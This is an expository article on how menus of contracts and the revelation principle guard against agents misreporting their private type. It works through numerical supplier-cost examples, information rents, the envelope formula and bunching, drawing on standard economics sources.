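# Menus of contracts and the revelation principle as a defence against type misreporting

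## What is type misreporting in a principal-agent problem?

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, that has interests of its own and knows something the principal does not. Economists call the private knowledge that matters for the deal the agent's type. It might be a driver's skill when an insurer covers the driver, or a firm's cost when a defence ministry buys missiles that only that firm can make. Type misreporting means claiming to be another type, or behaving like one, to get better terms. The standard defence is a menu of contracts priced so that each type does best by choosing the contract meant for it. The revelation principle, a theorem from the 1970s, gives conditions under which no other scheme can do better.

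The economist Jacob Marschak clearly recognized the problem of misreporting in 1955, but wrote that he would have to leave incentives aside. Planning theorists in the 1960s designed procedures in which firms and a central office exchanged figures, and mostly did not ask whether the firms would report honestly. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) dates the change in approach to 1972, when Leonid Hurwicz asked what incentive people have to communicate what they know. Hurwicz, Roger Myerson and Eric Maskin shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for the theory that followed.

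According to Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, the problem arises when the principal and the agent want different things and the agent has information that the principal lacks. Without the conflict, the agent would tell the principal what it knows, and without the private information, the principal could write a contract that dictated exactly what the agent must do, even if the agent cared little for the principal's aims.

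### The contract and its constraints

A contract specifies what the agent delivers and what the principal pays, such as five units for 25. A court can enforce these terms because it can verify deliveries and payments. It cannot observe what the agent knows or, in the basic model, inspect its accounts, so it could not enforce a clause that began "if your true cost is 2".

A principal may know how common each type is without knowing any one agent's type. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) gives the example of a telephone company that knows what share of its customers are heavy users but not which customers they are. Those shares are the company's prior, the probabilities it assigns to the types before anyone signs a contract. Laffont and Martimort assume that the principal and agent both know the prior and that each knows the other knows it, which is a strong assumption about real buyers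 and suppliers.

A telephone company can offer a menu of contracts by publishing several tariffs and letting customers choose among them. A useful menu must satisfy two kinds of constraint. The participation constraint requires each type of agent to do at least as well by accepting its contract as by walking away. Adam Smith had this idea in 1776, when he observed that a worker's wages must at least be enough to live on. The incentive constraint requires each type to do at least as well with its own contract as with another type's. For the telephone company, this means heavy users must do at least as well on their own tariff as on the light users' tariff. Arrow shows that a company violates this constraint if it charges each group the most that group would be willing to pay, because every heavy user then signs up as a light one.

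In the basic model, the agent learns its type before the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The agent then accepts or refuses, and if it accepts, the parties carry out the contract. The principal therefore has all the bargaining power, and any gain the agent makes beyond its next best option comes from knowing more than the principal.

### Hidden information and hidden effort

An agent can hide an action or a fact from the principal. A patient cannot tell whether a physician is being as diligent as possible, and a life insurance applicant may know better than the company how likely an early death is. Arrow called these two cases hidden action and hidden information. The older names, moral hazard and adverse selection, come from the insurance trade, where a fire policy makes the owner less careful and can even reward arson. Arrow thought the older names properly fitted only special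 cases.

Rasmusen (2005), in *Moral Hazard*, uses one workplace to distinguish hidden effort from hidden information. If the employer knows the worker's ability but cannot see how hard the worker tries, the problem is hidden effort. If the worker knows their own ability from the start and the employer does not, the problem is hidden information, and ability is the worker's type. Rasmusen adds an intermediate case in which neither side knows the worker's ability when they sign the contract, and the worker discovers it on the job. This worker cannot take their ability into account when deciding whether to sign.

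Myerson distinguishes hidden information, where the principal needs the agent to be honest, from hidden effort, where the principal needs the agent to be obedient. Misreporting is a failure of honesty, and a bonus for good results, the usual remedy for slack effort, does not by itself prevent it.

The meaning of "principal-agent problem" varies by field. *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020), a theoretical computer science paper, uses the term only for hidden effort and contrasts it with mechanism design, the study of rules for people with private information. Laffont and Martimort use it for both hidden effort and private information, as economists more commonly do.

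### A supplier whose cost is 2 or 5

The simplest model in Laffont and Martimort's book has a buyer and a supplier whose unit cost is either low or high. For example, the cost might be 2 or 5 per unit, each with probability one half. The supplier knows its own cost, but the buyer knows only the probabilities. The buyer values q units at 10q − q²/2, so each additional unit is worth a little less than the last, about 10 − q when the buyer already has q. There are no fixed costs, and a supplier who refuses the deal earns nothing.

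Suppose first that the buyer can see the cost. The buyer does best by ordering until one more unit is worth exactly what it costs to make. With a cost of 2, that means 10 − q = 2, or 8 units. They are worth 80 − 32 = 48 to the buyer, who pays the supplier's cost of 16 and keeps 32. With a cost of 5, the buyer orders 5 units, worth 50 − 12.5 = 37.5, pays 25 and keeps 12.5. On average the buyer earns 22.25. The supplier makes no profit in either case, but it accepts because it would do no better by refusing.

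If the buyer can't observe the supplier's cost, it might simply ask, believe the answer, and pay that amount per unit. A supplier whose cost is 5 would then tell the truth, because claiming 2 would mean delivering 8 units for 16 when they cost 40 to make. A supplier whose cost is 2 would do better to claim 5. It would receive an order for 5 units for 25, make them for 10, and earn a profit of 15, compared with no profit if it told the truth.

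| Supplier's true cost | Buyer sees the cost: order and payment | Buyer's profit | Buyer asks and believes: order and payment | Buyer's profit | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 units for 16 | 32 | 5 units for 25 | 12.5 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 units for 25 | 12.5 | 5 units for 25 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Average | | 22.25 | | 12.5 | 7.5 |

The buyer's average profit falls by 9.75. When the cost is 2, the buyer loses 19.5 compared with the known-cost deal. Of this, 15 goes to the supplier. The other 4.5 is lost to both because the lie prevents the sixth, seventh and eighth units from being traded. Those units are worth 10.5 to the buyer and would have cost only 6 to make.

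Misreporting can lose the buyer money even if the buyer isn't fooled. Both kinds of supplier answer "5", so the answer carries no information, and a buyer who thought about it would still give each cost a probability of one half. The loss comes from the rule that turns the answer into an order and a payment. A lie is only worth telling if the buyer thinks it could be true. The buyer knows that the cost is 2 or 5, so would recognise a claim of 7 as false.

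The constraints show where the rule breaks. Write (q, t) for the quantity and payment meant for the supplier with cost 2, and (Q, T) for those meant for the supplier with cost 5. Then a menu that both types accept, and from which each picks its own contract, has to satisfy four inequalities:

- t − 2q ≥ T − 2Q (the cost-2 supplier does not prefer the other contract)
- T − 5Q ≥ t − 5q (the cost-5 supplier does not prefer the other contract)
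- t − 2q ≥ 0 (the cost-2 supplier accepts)
- T − 5Q ≥ 0 (the cost-5 supplier accepts)

The naive buyer offers 8 units for 16 and 5 units for 25. Both suppliers accept and earn exactly 0. The cost-5 supplier keeps its own contract because switching would lose it 24. Only the first inequality fails, because the cheap supplier earns 0 from its own contract and would earn 15 from the other. To fix this, the buyer has to make the cheap supplier's own contract more attractive to it or the other contract less so. The best menu does some of both, at a cost to the buyer.

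Even rules that look sensible can reward misreporting. In an example of Myerson's, a mediator helps a seller and a buyer to trade a single object. It is worth 0 or 80 to the seller and 100 or 20 to the buyer, and all four combinations are equally likely. The mediator asks both for their values, recommends a sale whenever the buyer's reported value is higher, and sets the price halfway between the two reports. If a seller who values the object at 0 reports honestly to the mediator, and the buyer does too, the price is 10 half the time and 50 the other half, so the seller's expected profit is 30. If the seller instead claims 80, the sale falls through half the time, but the price is otherwise 90, which raises the expected profit to 45.

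### Lying in words and lying by conduct

Real suppliers have made false statements like the cheap supplier's in the example. In October 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Raytheon Company to Pay Over $950M in Connection with Defective Pricing* announced that the arms maker had admitted to giving the Defense Department false information while negotiating two contracts, one for Patriot missile systems and one to run a radar. The Defense Department overpaid by more than $111 million. The Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 gives government negotiators access to a supplier's cost data when there is only one supplier and no rival bids to compare. Raytheon also admitted to breaking that law by not disclosing labour and material costs. One case cannot show how common such lies are, but it illustrates the limits of prosecution as a remedy, because the government could recover its money only where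 there was a record of the true costs, and the false information went back to 2012.

A supplier can also misreport its type without saying anything. Suppose the buyer asks no questions and offers both orders, 8 units for 16 or 5 units for 25. The cheap supplier picks the second and earns the same 15. Laffont and Martimort stress that the incentive constraints still apply, because they are conditions on what the agent chooses, whether or not the two sides communicate.

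Agents can also mislead through their conduct over a longer period. Arrow describes factories in a centrally planned economy, which know their own capacity better than the planners do and may hide part of it to get an easier target. A factory can do that by producing less than it could. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) formally models this kind of deception in games where a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. The follower responds as the type it pretends to be would, even when another response would serve it better at that moment. A principal who distrusts what agents say and relies on what they do can therefore still be deceived.

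The principal can still ask the agent to report its type. In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, Baron and Myerson (1982) studied a regulator who does not know a monopolist's costs and uses the firm's own cost report to set its price and subsidy. They designed the rule linking the report to the price and subsidy. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the scientific background to that year's Nobel prize, states the premise behind all such work, that agents will be truthful only if it is in their self-interest.

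Two questions remain. The first is which contract terms make truthful reporting an agent's best reply, and what those terms cost the principal. The second is under what conditions the terms stop working, particularly conditions that let the agent exploit what the principal believes, learns or assumes about the agent.

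## What does the revelation principle say, and why is it true?

A buyer who knows only that its supplier's unit cost is 2 or 5 can choose among endless schemes. It might ask for the cost, invite a quote, haggle for several rounds or post a price list. By the revelation principle, whatever any of these schemes achieves can also be achieved by a direct mechanism that gives the supplier no reason to lie about its cost. The buyer therefore needs to search only among such mechanisms, rather than compare every possible scheme.

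### The principle for one agent

A mechanism consists of the messages that the agent may send and a rule g that turns each message m into an outcome and a payment, g(m). The messages can be numbers, bids or ticks in a box. If the mechanism runs over several rounds, the agent's full plan of what to do in each round counts as one message. An agent of type θ gains u(g(m), θ) from sending m, and chooses a message m*(θ) that maximizes this gain.

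The revelation principle is that, for any mechanism g and any such choice of messages m*, there is a direct mechanism with two properties. Every type does at least as well by reporting its own type as by claiming another, and every type that reports truthfully gets the same outcome and payment as it got under g.

Suppose, for example, that the buyer lets the supplier name a price p per unit and promises to order 10 − p units, the quantity at which one more unit is worth p. A supplier with cost c earns (p − c)(10 − p), which is largest when p = (10 + c)/2. Both suppliers therefore quote more than their cost. The cost-2 supplier quotes 6 and sells 4 units for 24 in total, and the cost-5 supplier quotes 7.5 and sells 2.5 units for 18.75 in total.

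The buyer can replace this with a direct mechanism by asking the supplier for its cost and working out the quote itself. If the supplier answers 2, the buyer orders 4 units for 24, and if it answers 5, the buyer orders 2.5 units for 18.75. A cost-2 supplier earns 16 by telling the truth. Claiming 5 would earn it 13.75, the same as quoting 7.5 under the old scheme, where it chose to quote 6 instead. A cost-5 supplier earns 6.25 by telling the truth and 4 by claiming 2.

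The general proof is the same argument without the numbers:

1. Because m*(θ) is type θ's best message, u(g(m*(θ)), θ) ≥ u(g(m), θ) for every message m.
2. Define a direct mechanism h by h(θ) = g(m*(θ)). When the agent claims a type, the principal looks up the message that this type would have sent and applies the old rule to it.
3. If type θ claims to be θ′, it gets g(m*(θ′)). Since m*(θ′) is one of the messages in step 1, u(h(θ), θ) ≥ u(h(θ′), θ), so the lie does not pay.
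4. Every type gains exactly what it gained before, so any type that was willing to accept the old mechanism is willing to accept the new one.

Myerson explains step 3 by noting that an agent who could gain by lying to the new mechanism could have gained under the old one by lying to itself about its type. But an agent who was already choosing its best message could not have gained this way.

The proof works for bad mechanisms as well as good ones. In the example, the buyer earns 8 from the cheap supplier and 3.125 from the expensive one, an average of about 5.56, whether it invites quotes or uses the equivalent mechanism that asks for costs. That is less than the 12.5 it earned by asking for costs and believing the answers. The principle narrows the buyer's search. Any scheme ends with an order and a payment for each type, and these must satisfy the four inequalities set out earlier, so the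 buyer only has to find the best four numbers that do.

### The principle for several agents

With several agents, one agent's best message may depend on what the others send. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, proved one version of the principle for agents whose best message is the same whatever the others do, and another for agents who must form expectations about the others.

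The first version concerns dominant strategies. A strategy is dominant if it is an agent's best choice whatever the other agents do. If every type of every agent has a dominant strategy in some mechanism, there is a direct mechanism with the same outcomes in which telling the truth is dominant. Suppose each bidder in an auction knows what the object is worth to them, and the price rises until one bidder remains. Each does best to stay in until the price reaches their value, whatever the rivals do. The auctioneer could instead ask the bidders for their values, work out where the bidding would have stopped, and sell to the highest bidder at the second-highest value. No bidder would have a reason to misstate their value.

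The second version is Bayesian. Each agent knows its own type, assigns probabilities to the others' types, and maximises its expected gain. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best reply, on average over those probabilities, to the others' strategies. For any such equilibrium of any mechanism, some direct mechanism has a truthful equilibrium with the same outcomes.

Suppose two bidders submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each thinks the other's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. In equilibrium, each bids half their value. In the direct version, the auctioneer asks for the values and enters half of each as a bid. A bidder with a value of 80 who reports r wins with probability r/100 and pays r/2 if they win, for an expected gain of (80 − r/2) × r/100, which is largest at r = 80. This assumes the other bidder is honest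 too. If the other always reported 60, the bidder would do better to report 61 and pay 30.50 than to report 80 and pay 40.

The principal therefore needs to know more in the Bayesian version. Dasgupta and colleagues assumed that the planner who designs the mechanism knows the probabilities the agents assign to one another's types, but not the types themselves. They suggested that everyone might come to share such probabilities if the planner published past frequencies. They also proved that truth-telling is an equilibrium for every possible set of beliefs only if it is a dominant strategy. Otherwise, some agent would want to lie when the others had a particular combination of types, and it will lie if it is certain that they have that combination.

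The reduction to direct mechanisms has limits. The proof relies on beliefs about types, which stay the same when the principal swaps one mechanism for another. If agents instead hold beliefs about what messages the others will send, a new mechanism with new messages needs new beliefs, and there may be no equivalent direct mechanism. There may also be none if agents judge each message by the worst outcome it could lead to.

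### Who discovered it

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits the first version of the revelation principle to the philosopher Allan Gibbard. His *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) proves that all significant voting systems that leave nothing to chance sometimes reward a voter for misrepresenting their preferences. The proof uses a more general theorem about game forms, which are the rules of a game without the players' preferences. Only a trivial game form can guarantee every player a dominant strategy whatever their preferences are. With three or more possible outcomes, dictatorships are almost the only game forms that do this. Economists responded partly by restricting the preferences they considered and partly by moving to the less demanding Bayesian equilibrium.

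Several people then found the Bayesian version independently. Myerson's Nobel lecture lists Bengt Holmström's 1977 thesis, Robert Rosenthal's 1978 paper, his own work, the 1979 paper by Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, and a 1981 paper by Milton Harris and Robert Townsend. Publication dates are a poor guide to who came first. Myerson's *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem*, for example, was a discussion paper dated July 1977, but the journal article did not appear until 1979. Hammond (1993), in *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies*, gives a longer list and writes that "a number of us" discovered the principle more or less independently. They were studying different problems, including voting, bargaining and the arbitration of disputes, and the proof is short enough for many people to find.

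In 1982 Myerson extended the principle to agents who also take actions that nobody else can see. In his proof, each agent confidentially reports its type to a trustworthy mediator. The mediator works out what each agent would have reported under the old mechanism, lies included, what the mechanism would then have told it to do, and what it would actually have done. The mediator privately recommends that final action to the agent. An agent who gained by lying to the mediator or ignoring the recommendation would have had a better strategy under the old mechanism. Myerson calls a plan incentive compatible if it is an equilibrium for everybody to be honest and obedient. The supplier example has no hidden action, so honesty is the only requirement.

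### A direct mechanism as a menu

A buyer with a direct mechanism can let the supplier choose from a list of orders instead of asking it a question. In the price-quote example, the list would contain the order for a supplier that answers 2, which is 4 units for 24, and the order for one that answers 5, which is 2.5 units for 18.75. Each type would pick the order it would have received for an honest answer, because that order is better for it.

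For any truthful direct mechanism with one agent, there is a menu or price schedule that leads to the same result. Economists call this the taxation principle, and Martimort and Stole (2001), in *The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games*, credit it to Roger Guesnerie and Jean-Charles Rochet. If a seller's mechanism assigns a customer of type θ the quantity q(θ) at the price p(θ), the seller can publish the price of each quantity instead of asking for the customer's type.

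The payment can depend on the claimed type only through the quantity ordered. Suppose two answers both led the buyer to order 4 units, but one paid 24 and the other 26. Every supplier who wanted to sell 4 units would give the answer that paid 26, and the other would go unused. The supplier's words matter only through the order they lead to, and Martimort and Stole remark that it makes no difference whether the parties communicate in English, in French or without speaking.

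A menu can also be converted into a direct mechanism. If a menu has a hundred contracts and the agent has two possible types, the principal can remove every contract that neither type would choose and label the rest with the types that choose them. This leaves a direct mechanism with at most two contracts. With one agent, then, menus and direct mechanisms are equivalent, and a menu never needs more contracts than there are types.

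### What happens to the lies

Under the truthful mechanism constructed in the proof, the agent keeps whatever he gained by lying. Rasmusen (2003), in *Mechanism Design*, illustrates this with an income tax. Suppose that anyone who earns $70,000 can claim to earn $50,000 without being caught. The legislature can rewrite the code to charge the same tax on both incomes. Nobody then has any reason to lie, and the government collects as much as before. Rasmusen's other example is a mother who promises never to punish her daughter for anything the daughter confesses. The daughter will not lie to her, but may well continue to misbehave.

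A buyer who asks the supplier's cost and believes the answer is in the same position as the tax office. The equivalent truthful mechanism orders 5 units for 25 whatever cost the supplier reports, and the low-cost supplier still earns 15. To do better, the buyer has to change the orders and payments. Rasmusen thinks the principle helps more by simplifying contracts than by improving outcomes.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes direct mechanisms as a research tool that economists do not intend as a description of real institutions. The revelation principle is therefore not a recommendation to ask people their types. The researcher finds the best direct mechanism, which is a well-defined mathematical task, and then translates it into something more realistic. With one agent, the researcher can do this using the taxation principle, and the result may be an ordinary price list that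 doesn't mention types.

The revelation principle is most useful for showing that something cannot be done. Myerson looked for the honest plan that produces the most trade in the example of the seller, the buyer and the mediator who splits the difference. When both are eager (the seller's value is 0 and the buyer's is 100), they always trade at 50. When only one is eager, they trade with probability 5/6, at 20 if the eager one is the seller and at 80 if it is the buyer. An eager seller expects 33.33 from either honesty or lying, so the honesty constraint only just holds.

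Under this plan, the two fail one time in twelve to make a trade that would have benefited both. By the revelation principle, as long as both can walk away and no outsider subsidises them, no other procedure can reliably get them to trade more often, whether it is haggling, arbitration or something nobody has thought of.

### The conditions the proof uses

Hammond warns that people often misread the principle as a sufficient condition when it is only a necessary one. Any result a mechanism can bring about must satisfy the incentive constraints, but a result that satisfies them need not come about. This is because the constraints make the truth a best reply, but not necessarily the only one. An eager seller in Myerson's plan, for example, loses nothing by lying, and Martimort and Stole note that economists assume an indifferent agent tells the truth. Rasmusen observes that the slightest taste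 for honesty would break such ties, and that a strong enough taste would remove the problem of misreporting.

The full list of conditions is longer, and each of them can fail:

- The principal commits to the rule. In the price-quote example, a buyer who hears "2" would rather order 8 units for slightly more than 16 than keep its promise to buy 4 for 24. A supplier who expects the buyer to break its promise has a reason to answer 5 (see "What if the principal cannot promise to ignore what it learns?").
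- Every type can send every message, and lying costs nothing. The proof compares the cost-2 supplier's own message with the cost-5 supplier's, which only makes sense if the cost-2 supplier could have sent both. Rasmusen (1999), in *The Revelation Principle and Moral Hazard with Hidden Knowledge*, points out that this is the usual assumption and that an agent who can stay silent but cannot lie behaves differently (see "What if the agent can tell only some lies, or pays to lie?").
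- There is only one principal. Striking unused contracts off a menu is harmless when nobody else is dealing with the agent, but with rival principals an unused contract can affect what the rivals offer (see "Does the principle hold with several agents or several principals?").
- The agents play the equilibrium that the principal prefers. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proved that the principle holds in every environment only if the principal judges each mechanism by its best equilibrium, although well-chosen payments can often remove the others (see the same section).
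- The principal's model of the agent is right. To turn quotes into a direct mechanism, the buyer had to know which costs were possible and what a supplier with each cost would quote. It did not need the right prior, because the incentive constraints for a single agent contain no probabilities. A wrong prior leads the buyer to choose a less profitable menu, but each type still picks its own contract. Mistakes about the possible types, or about what the agent wants, can do more harm (see "What happens when the principal's model of the agent is slightly wrong?").

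## How is a menu built so that each type picks its own contract, and what does it cost?

In the supplier example, the buyer values q units at 10q − q²/2. It wants the menu, (q, t) for the cost-2 supplier and (Q, T) for the cost-5 supplier, that gives it the highest average profit while satisfying the four inequalities set out earlier:

1. t − 2q ≥ T − 2Q
2. T − 5Q ≥ t − 5q
3. t − 2q ≥ 0
4. T − 5Q ≥ 0

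### The two constraints that bind

A constraint binds if its two sides are equal at the best menu. Inequality 3 never binds here while the buyer orders anything from the cost-5 supplier. By inequality 1, the cost-2 supplier earns at least T − 2Q from its own contract, which is what it could earn by taking the other one. T − 2Q is more than T − 5Q, which is at least zero by inequality 4, so the cost-2 supplier earns more than zero.

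We can set inequality 2 aside for now, since the problem so far has been the cost-2 supplier posing as the cost-5 supplier. If inequality 4 had slack, the cost-5 supplier would make a profit, and the buyer could lower T a little. The cost-5 supplier would still accept, and the cost-2 supplier would gain less from choosing the cost-5 contract. So at the best menu T = 5Q. If inequality 1 had slack, the buyer could lower t in the same way, so t − 2q = T − 2Q, which gives t = 2q + 3Q.

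The cheap supplier's profit is therefore 3Q. This is its information rent, which it earns because it can always take the other type's contract and make each of those Q units for 3 less than the buyer pays. Inequality 2 holds whenever q is larger than Q, because a cost-5 supplier that took the cheap supplier's contract would then earn 3Q − 3q, which is a loss.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, researchers often skip the middle step and assume which constraints bind, and that assumption can be wrong. For example, a seller that does not know how good its customers' alternatives are may leave some of them extra surplus to attract them, and the constraint that binds can then run in the opposite direction from the one assumed.

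With the payments settled, only the two orders remain to be chosen. The buyer's average profit is

½(8q − q²/2 − 3Q) + ½(5Q − Q²/2).

The best q is 8, the same as when the buyer knows the cost. Raising Q by one unit gains the buyer about 5 − Q if the supplier is expensive, but adds 3 to the rent the buyer pays if the supplier is cheap. The two types are equally likely, so the buyer raises Q until 5 − Q = 3, which gives Q = 2. The menu is 8 units for 22, or 2 units for 10.

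The buyer earns 48 − 22 = 26 from the cheap supplier and 18 − 10 = 8 from the expensive one, an average of 17. Other sizes of the small order do worse, even with the payments adjusted to keep both types honest:

| Order from the cost-5 supplier | Buyer's profit from it | Rent to the cost-2 supplier | Buyer's profit from the cost-2 supplier | Buyer's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units for 25 | 12.5 | 15 | 17 | 14.75 |
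| 4 units for 20 | 12 | 12 | 20 | 16 |
| 3 units for 15 | 10.5 | 9 | 23 | 16.75 |
| 2 units for 10 | 8 | 6 | 26 | 17 |
| 1 unit for 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 29 | 16.75 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 32 | 16 |

The first row keeps the efficient order of 5 units. To stop the cheap supplier from taking that order, the buyer has to pay 31 for the 8 units, and the buyer earns 14.75. This is more than the 12.5 it earned by believing whatever the supplier answered, and 12.5 is also the most it can earn from any single contract that both types accept.

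### What the buyer pays for honesty

The buyer earns 5.25 less on average than the 22.25 it would earn if it knew the supplier's cost. Of this, 3 goes to the cheap supplier, as a rent of 6 paid half the time. The other 2.25 goes to neither side, and is lost because the buyer orders three fewer units from the expensive supplier. Those units would have been worth 19.5 to the buyer and cost 15 to make, so leaving them out loses 4.5 half the time.

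The buyer cuts the expensive supplier's order, even though that supplier is honest, because the cheap supplier is tempted to pose as expensive. The cheap supplier's order stays at 8 because the expensive supplier isn't tempted to pose as cheap, so the buyer would gain nothing by changing it.

Sellers face the same problem when they cannot tell buyers apart. Bourlès (2023), in *Theory of incentives*, describes a wine merchant who cannot distinguish sophisticated drinkers from frugal ones. The merchant sells the frugal drinkers a worse bottle than they would be willing to pay for, so that the sophisticated ones won't settle for it. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) explains why some distortion always raises the seller's profit. Cutting the cheap version slightly below its efficient quality loses the seller almost nothing, because the last bit of quality was worth only just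 what it cost to make, and it lets the seller charge noticeably more for the good version. In the table, going from 5 units to 4 loses the buyer 0.5 on the expensive supplier and saves it 3 on the cheap one.

How far to cut depends on the prior. If the supplier is cheap with probability ν, the condition that Laffont and Martimort derive for the small order becomes, in this example,

10 − Q = 5 + 3ν/(1 − ν).

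The right-hand side is the expensive supplier's virtual cost, meaning its real cost plus the extra expected rent that ordering a unit from it creates for the cheap supplier. At ν = ½ the virtual cost is 8. Cheap suppliers earn more when they are rare. If only one supplier in four is cheap, the virtual cost is 6, so the buyer orders 4 units from the expensive supplier and the cheap supplier's rent is 12. Once ν reaches 5/8, the virtual cost is 10, which equals the value of the first unit, and the buyer does best to offer only 8 units for 16, which the expensive supplier will decline.

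The rent also depends on when the parties sign. Laffont and Martimort show that the buyer can get the known-cost result if both sides sign before the supplier learns its cost and the supplier cares only about its average profit. In the example, the contract could be 8 units for 23.5 if the cost is 2, and 5 units for 17.5 if it is 5. The supplier then gains or loses 7.5 with equal probability, and the buyer earns 22.25. Neither type gains by misreporting, though the cheap supplier is indifferent because it earns 7.5 either way. The difficulty is that a supplier whose cost turns out to be 5 has to deliver at a loss, which a firm without reserves may be unable to do.

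### Costs spread evenly between 2 and 5

Suppose now that the supplier's cost θ can be any number from 2 to 5, all equally likely. The buyer needs an order q(θ) and a payment t(θ) for every cost, and each type must prefer its own contract to all the others. This gives infinitely many incentive constraints, but two conditions are enough to ensure that they all hold.

The first is monotonicity, which means that a supplier with a higher cost never gets a larger order. For any two costs θ < θ′, adding the two constraints that stop these types from imitating each other cancels the payments and leaves (θ′ − θ)(q(θ) − q(θ′)) ≥ 0.

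The second condition fixes the rent. Let U(θ) be the profit of a supplier with cost θ. This supplier can claim a slightly higher cost, θ + δ, and earn what that type earns plus δ on every unit, so U(θ) ≥ U(θ + δ) + δq(θ + δ). The type with cost θ + δ can imitate it in turn, so U(θ + δ) ≥ U(θ) − δq(θ). As δ shrinks, these two inequalities leave only one possibility, which is that profit falls at the rate q(θ) as the cost rises. Adding up from θ to 5 gives the envelope formula:

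U(θ) = U(5) + ∫ q(x) dx, with x running from θ to 5.

The buyer sets U(5) to zero. The MIT notes prove that a menu is truthful exactly when both conditions hold. To see why they suffice, suppose a supplier with cost θ claims a higher cost θ′. It earns U(θ′) plus (θ′ − θ) times q(θ′). If it tells the truth, it earns U(θ′) plus the sum of the orders for all the costs in between. None of those orders is smaller than q(θ′), so the supplier earns at least as much by telling the truth. The same reasoning rules out claiming a lower cost.

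The envelope formula determines the suppliers' rents once the buyer has chosen the orders. If the buyer orders one more unit from suppliers with costs in a narrow band at θ, every supplier with a lower cost can earn a little more by lying, so the buyer must pay all of them a little more. The extra rent per unit ordered is F(θ)/f(θ), where F(θ) is the probability that the cost is below θ and f(θ) is the density, the probability per unit of cost around θ. Adding this to θ gives the virtual cost, θ + F(θ)/f(θ).

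With costs spread evenly from 2 to 5, F(θ) = (θ − 2)/3 and f(θ) = 1/3, so the virtual cost is θ + (θ − 2) = 2θ − 2. The buyer orders until the value of one more unit, 10 − q, equals the virtual cost, which gives q(θ) = 12 − 2θ.

| Cost | Order if the buyer knows the cost | Order from the menu | Payment | Supplier's profit | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 31 | 15 | 17 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 26 | 8 | 16 |
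| 4 | 6 | 4 | 19 | 3 | 13 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Averaged over all costs, the buyer earns 14, compared with 21.5 if it knew the supplier's cost. Of the 7.5 it loses, 6 goes to the supplier as rent and 1.5 is lost trade. The cost-2 supplier now keeps 15, up from 6 in the two-type case, because it can imitate types whose costs are only slightly above its own instead of just one other type.

The buyer can offer this menu without asking suppliers about their costs. It announces that it will pay 6q − q²/4 − 1 for any quantity q from 2 to 8, which makes the price of one more unit 6 − q/2. A supplier sells more until that price falls to its cost, so a supplier with a cost of 3 sells 6 units, as in the table.

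### Why some types get the same contract

In the even-spread case, the virtual cost rises with the real cost, so the orders fall as they should. Other distributions don't guarantee this, so economists usually assume that F(θ)/f(θ) rises with θ, which is called the monotone hazard rate condition. Laffont and Martimort note that most single-peaked distributions meet it. The condition can fail when the distribution has a gap in the middle.

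Suppose a supplier's unit cost is 2 with probability 0.4, 3.5 with probability 0.1 and 5 with probability 0.5. Each unit ordered from the cost-3.5 supplier adds 1.5 to the rent of the cost-2 supplier, which is four times as common. The cost-3.5 supplier's virtual cost is 3.5 + 4 × 1.5 = 9.5, and the buyer would like to order only half a unit from it. Each unit ordered from the cost-5 supplier adds 1.5 to the rent of the other two, which together are as common as it is. Its virtual cost is 5 + 1.5 = 6.5, and the buyer would like to order 3.5 units from it.

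No payments can make every supplier choose its own contract from that menu. The middle supplier could take the cost-5 supplier's contract for 3.5 units and earn at least 5.25, so the buyer would have to pay it at least 7 for its own half unit. But the cost-5 supplier would then want the half-unit contract, because half a unit costs it only 2.5 to make.

The buyer does best by giving the two more expensive types the same contract, which economists call bunching. Their average virtual cost, weighted by how common they are, is 7, so the buyer orders 3 units from either one for 15. It orders 8 units from the cost-2 supplier for 25, and earns 15.5 on average. No supplier lies under this menu, but the buyer never learns which of the two more expensive types it is dealing with, and it would earn less if it tried to find out.

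With a continuous range of costs, the repair is called ironing, because the buyer flattens the order schedule over the stretch where it would have sloped the wrong way. Bourlès's rule for the usual case, where that stretch lies in the middle of the range, is that the flat part joins the rest of the schedule at both ends, and along it the buyer's marginal value equals the virtual cost on average, though not type by type. On a published price list, a bunch appears as a kink, where the price for one more unit drops suddenly and suppliers with a range of costs all stop at the same quantity.

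### Where the method came from

Much of this machinery comes from tax theory. In 1971 Mirrlees, in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, studied a government that wants to redistribute income but cannot see how able people are. According to the MIT notes, he was the first to use the theorem that combines monotonicity with the envelope formula. Mussa and Rosen applied the approach to a seller of goods of different quality in 1978, and Baron and Myerson applied it to a regulated monopolist in 1982. Their regulator maximises a weighted sum of consumers' surplus and the firm's profit. Laffont and Martimort point out that with equal weights, the principal would not mind paying rent and would order the efficient amount. In the two-type example that means 5 units from the expensive supplier and a rent of 15 for the cheap one. Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Monopoly with Incomplete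 Information*, showed that quantity discounts, quality ranges and piece rates for workers can be treated as one family of problems, and that quantity discounts are optimal for a seller in a broad class of cases.

All of these models rank the types along one line, and at any given order and payment a higher type always needs more money (or always less) to accept one more unit. This is called the single-crossing condition because the indifference curves of two types cross only once. In the supplier example it holds because an extra unit always costs one supplier 3 more to make than the other. Under this condition, if no type gains by imitating its neighbours, no type gains by imitating anyone further away. With twenty types, this reduces the incentive constraints from 380 to the 38 between neighbours. These models also take the supplier's cost as given. If the supplier can lower it by effort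 that the buyer does not see, the menu must also motivate that effort (see "Do menus still work when the agent's effort is hidden as well?").

### Types that differ in more than one way

An insurer would like to know both how likely a customer is to have an accident and how much the customer fears one. When customers differ in two ways like this, they have no natural order, so it is no longer obvious who is tempted to imitate whom.

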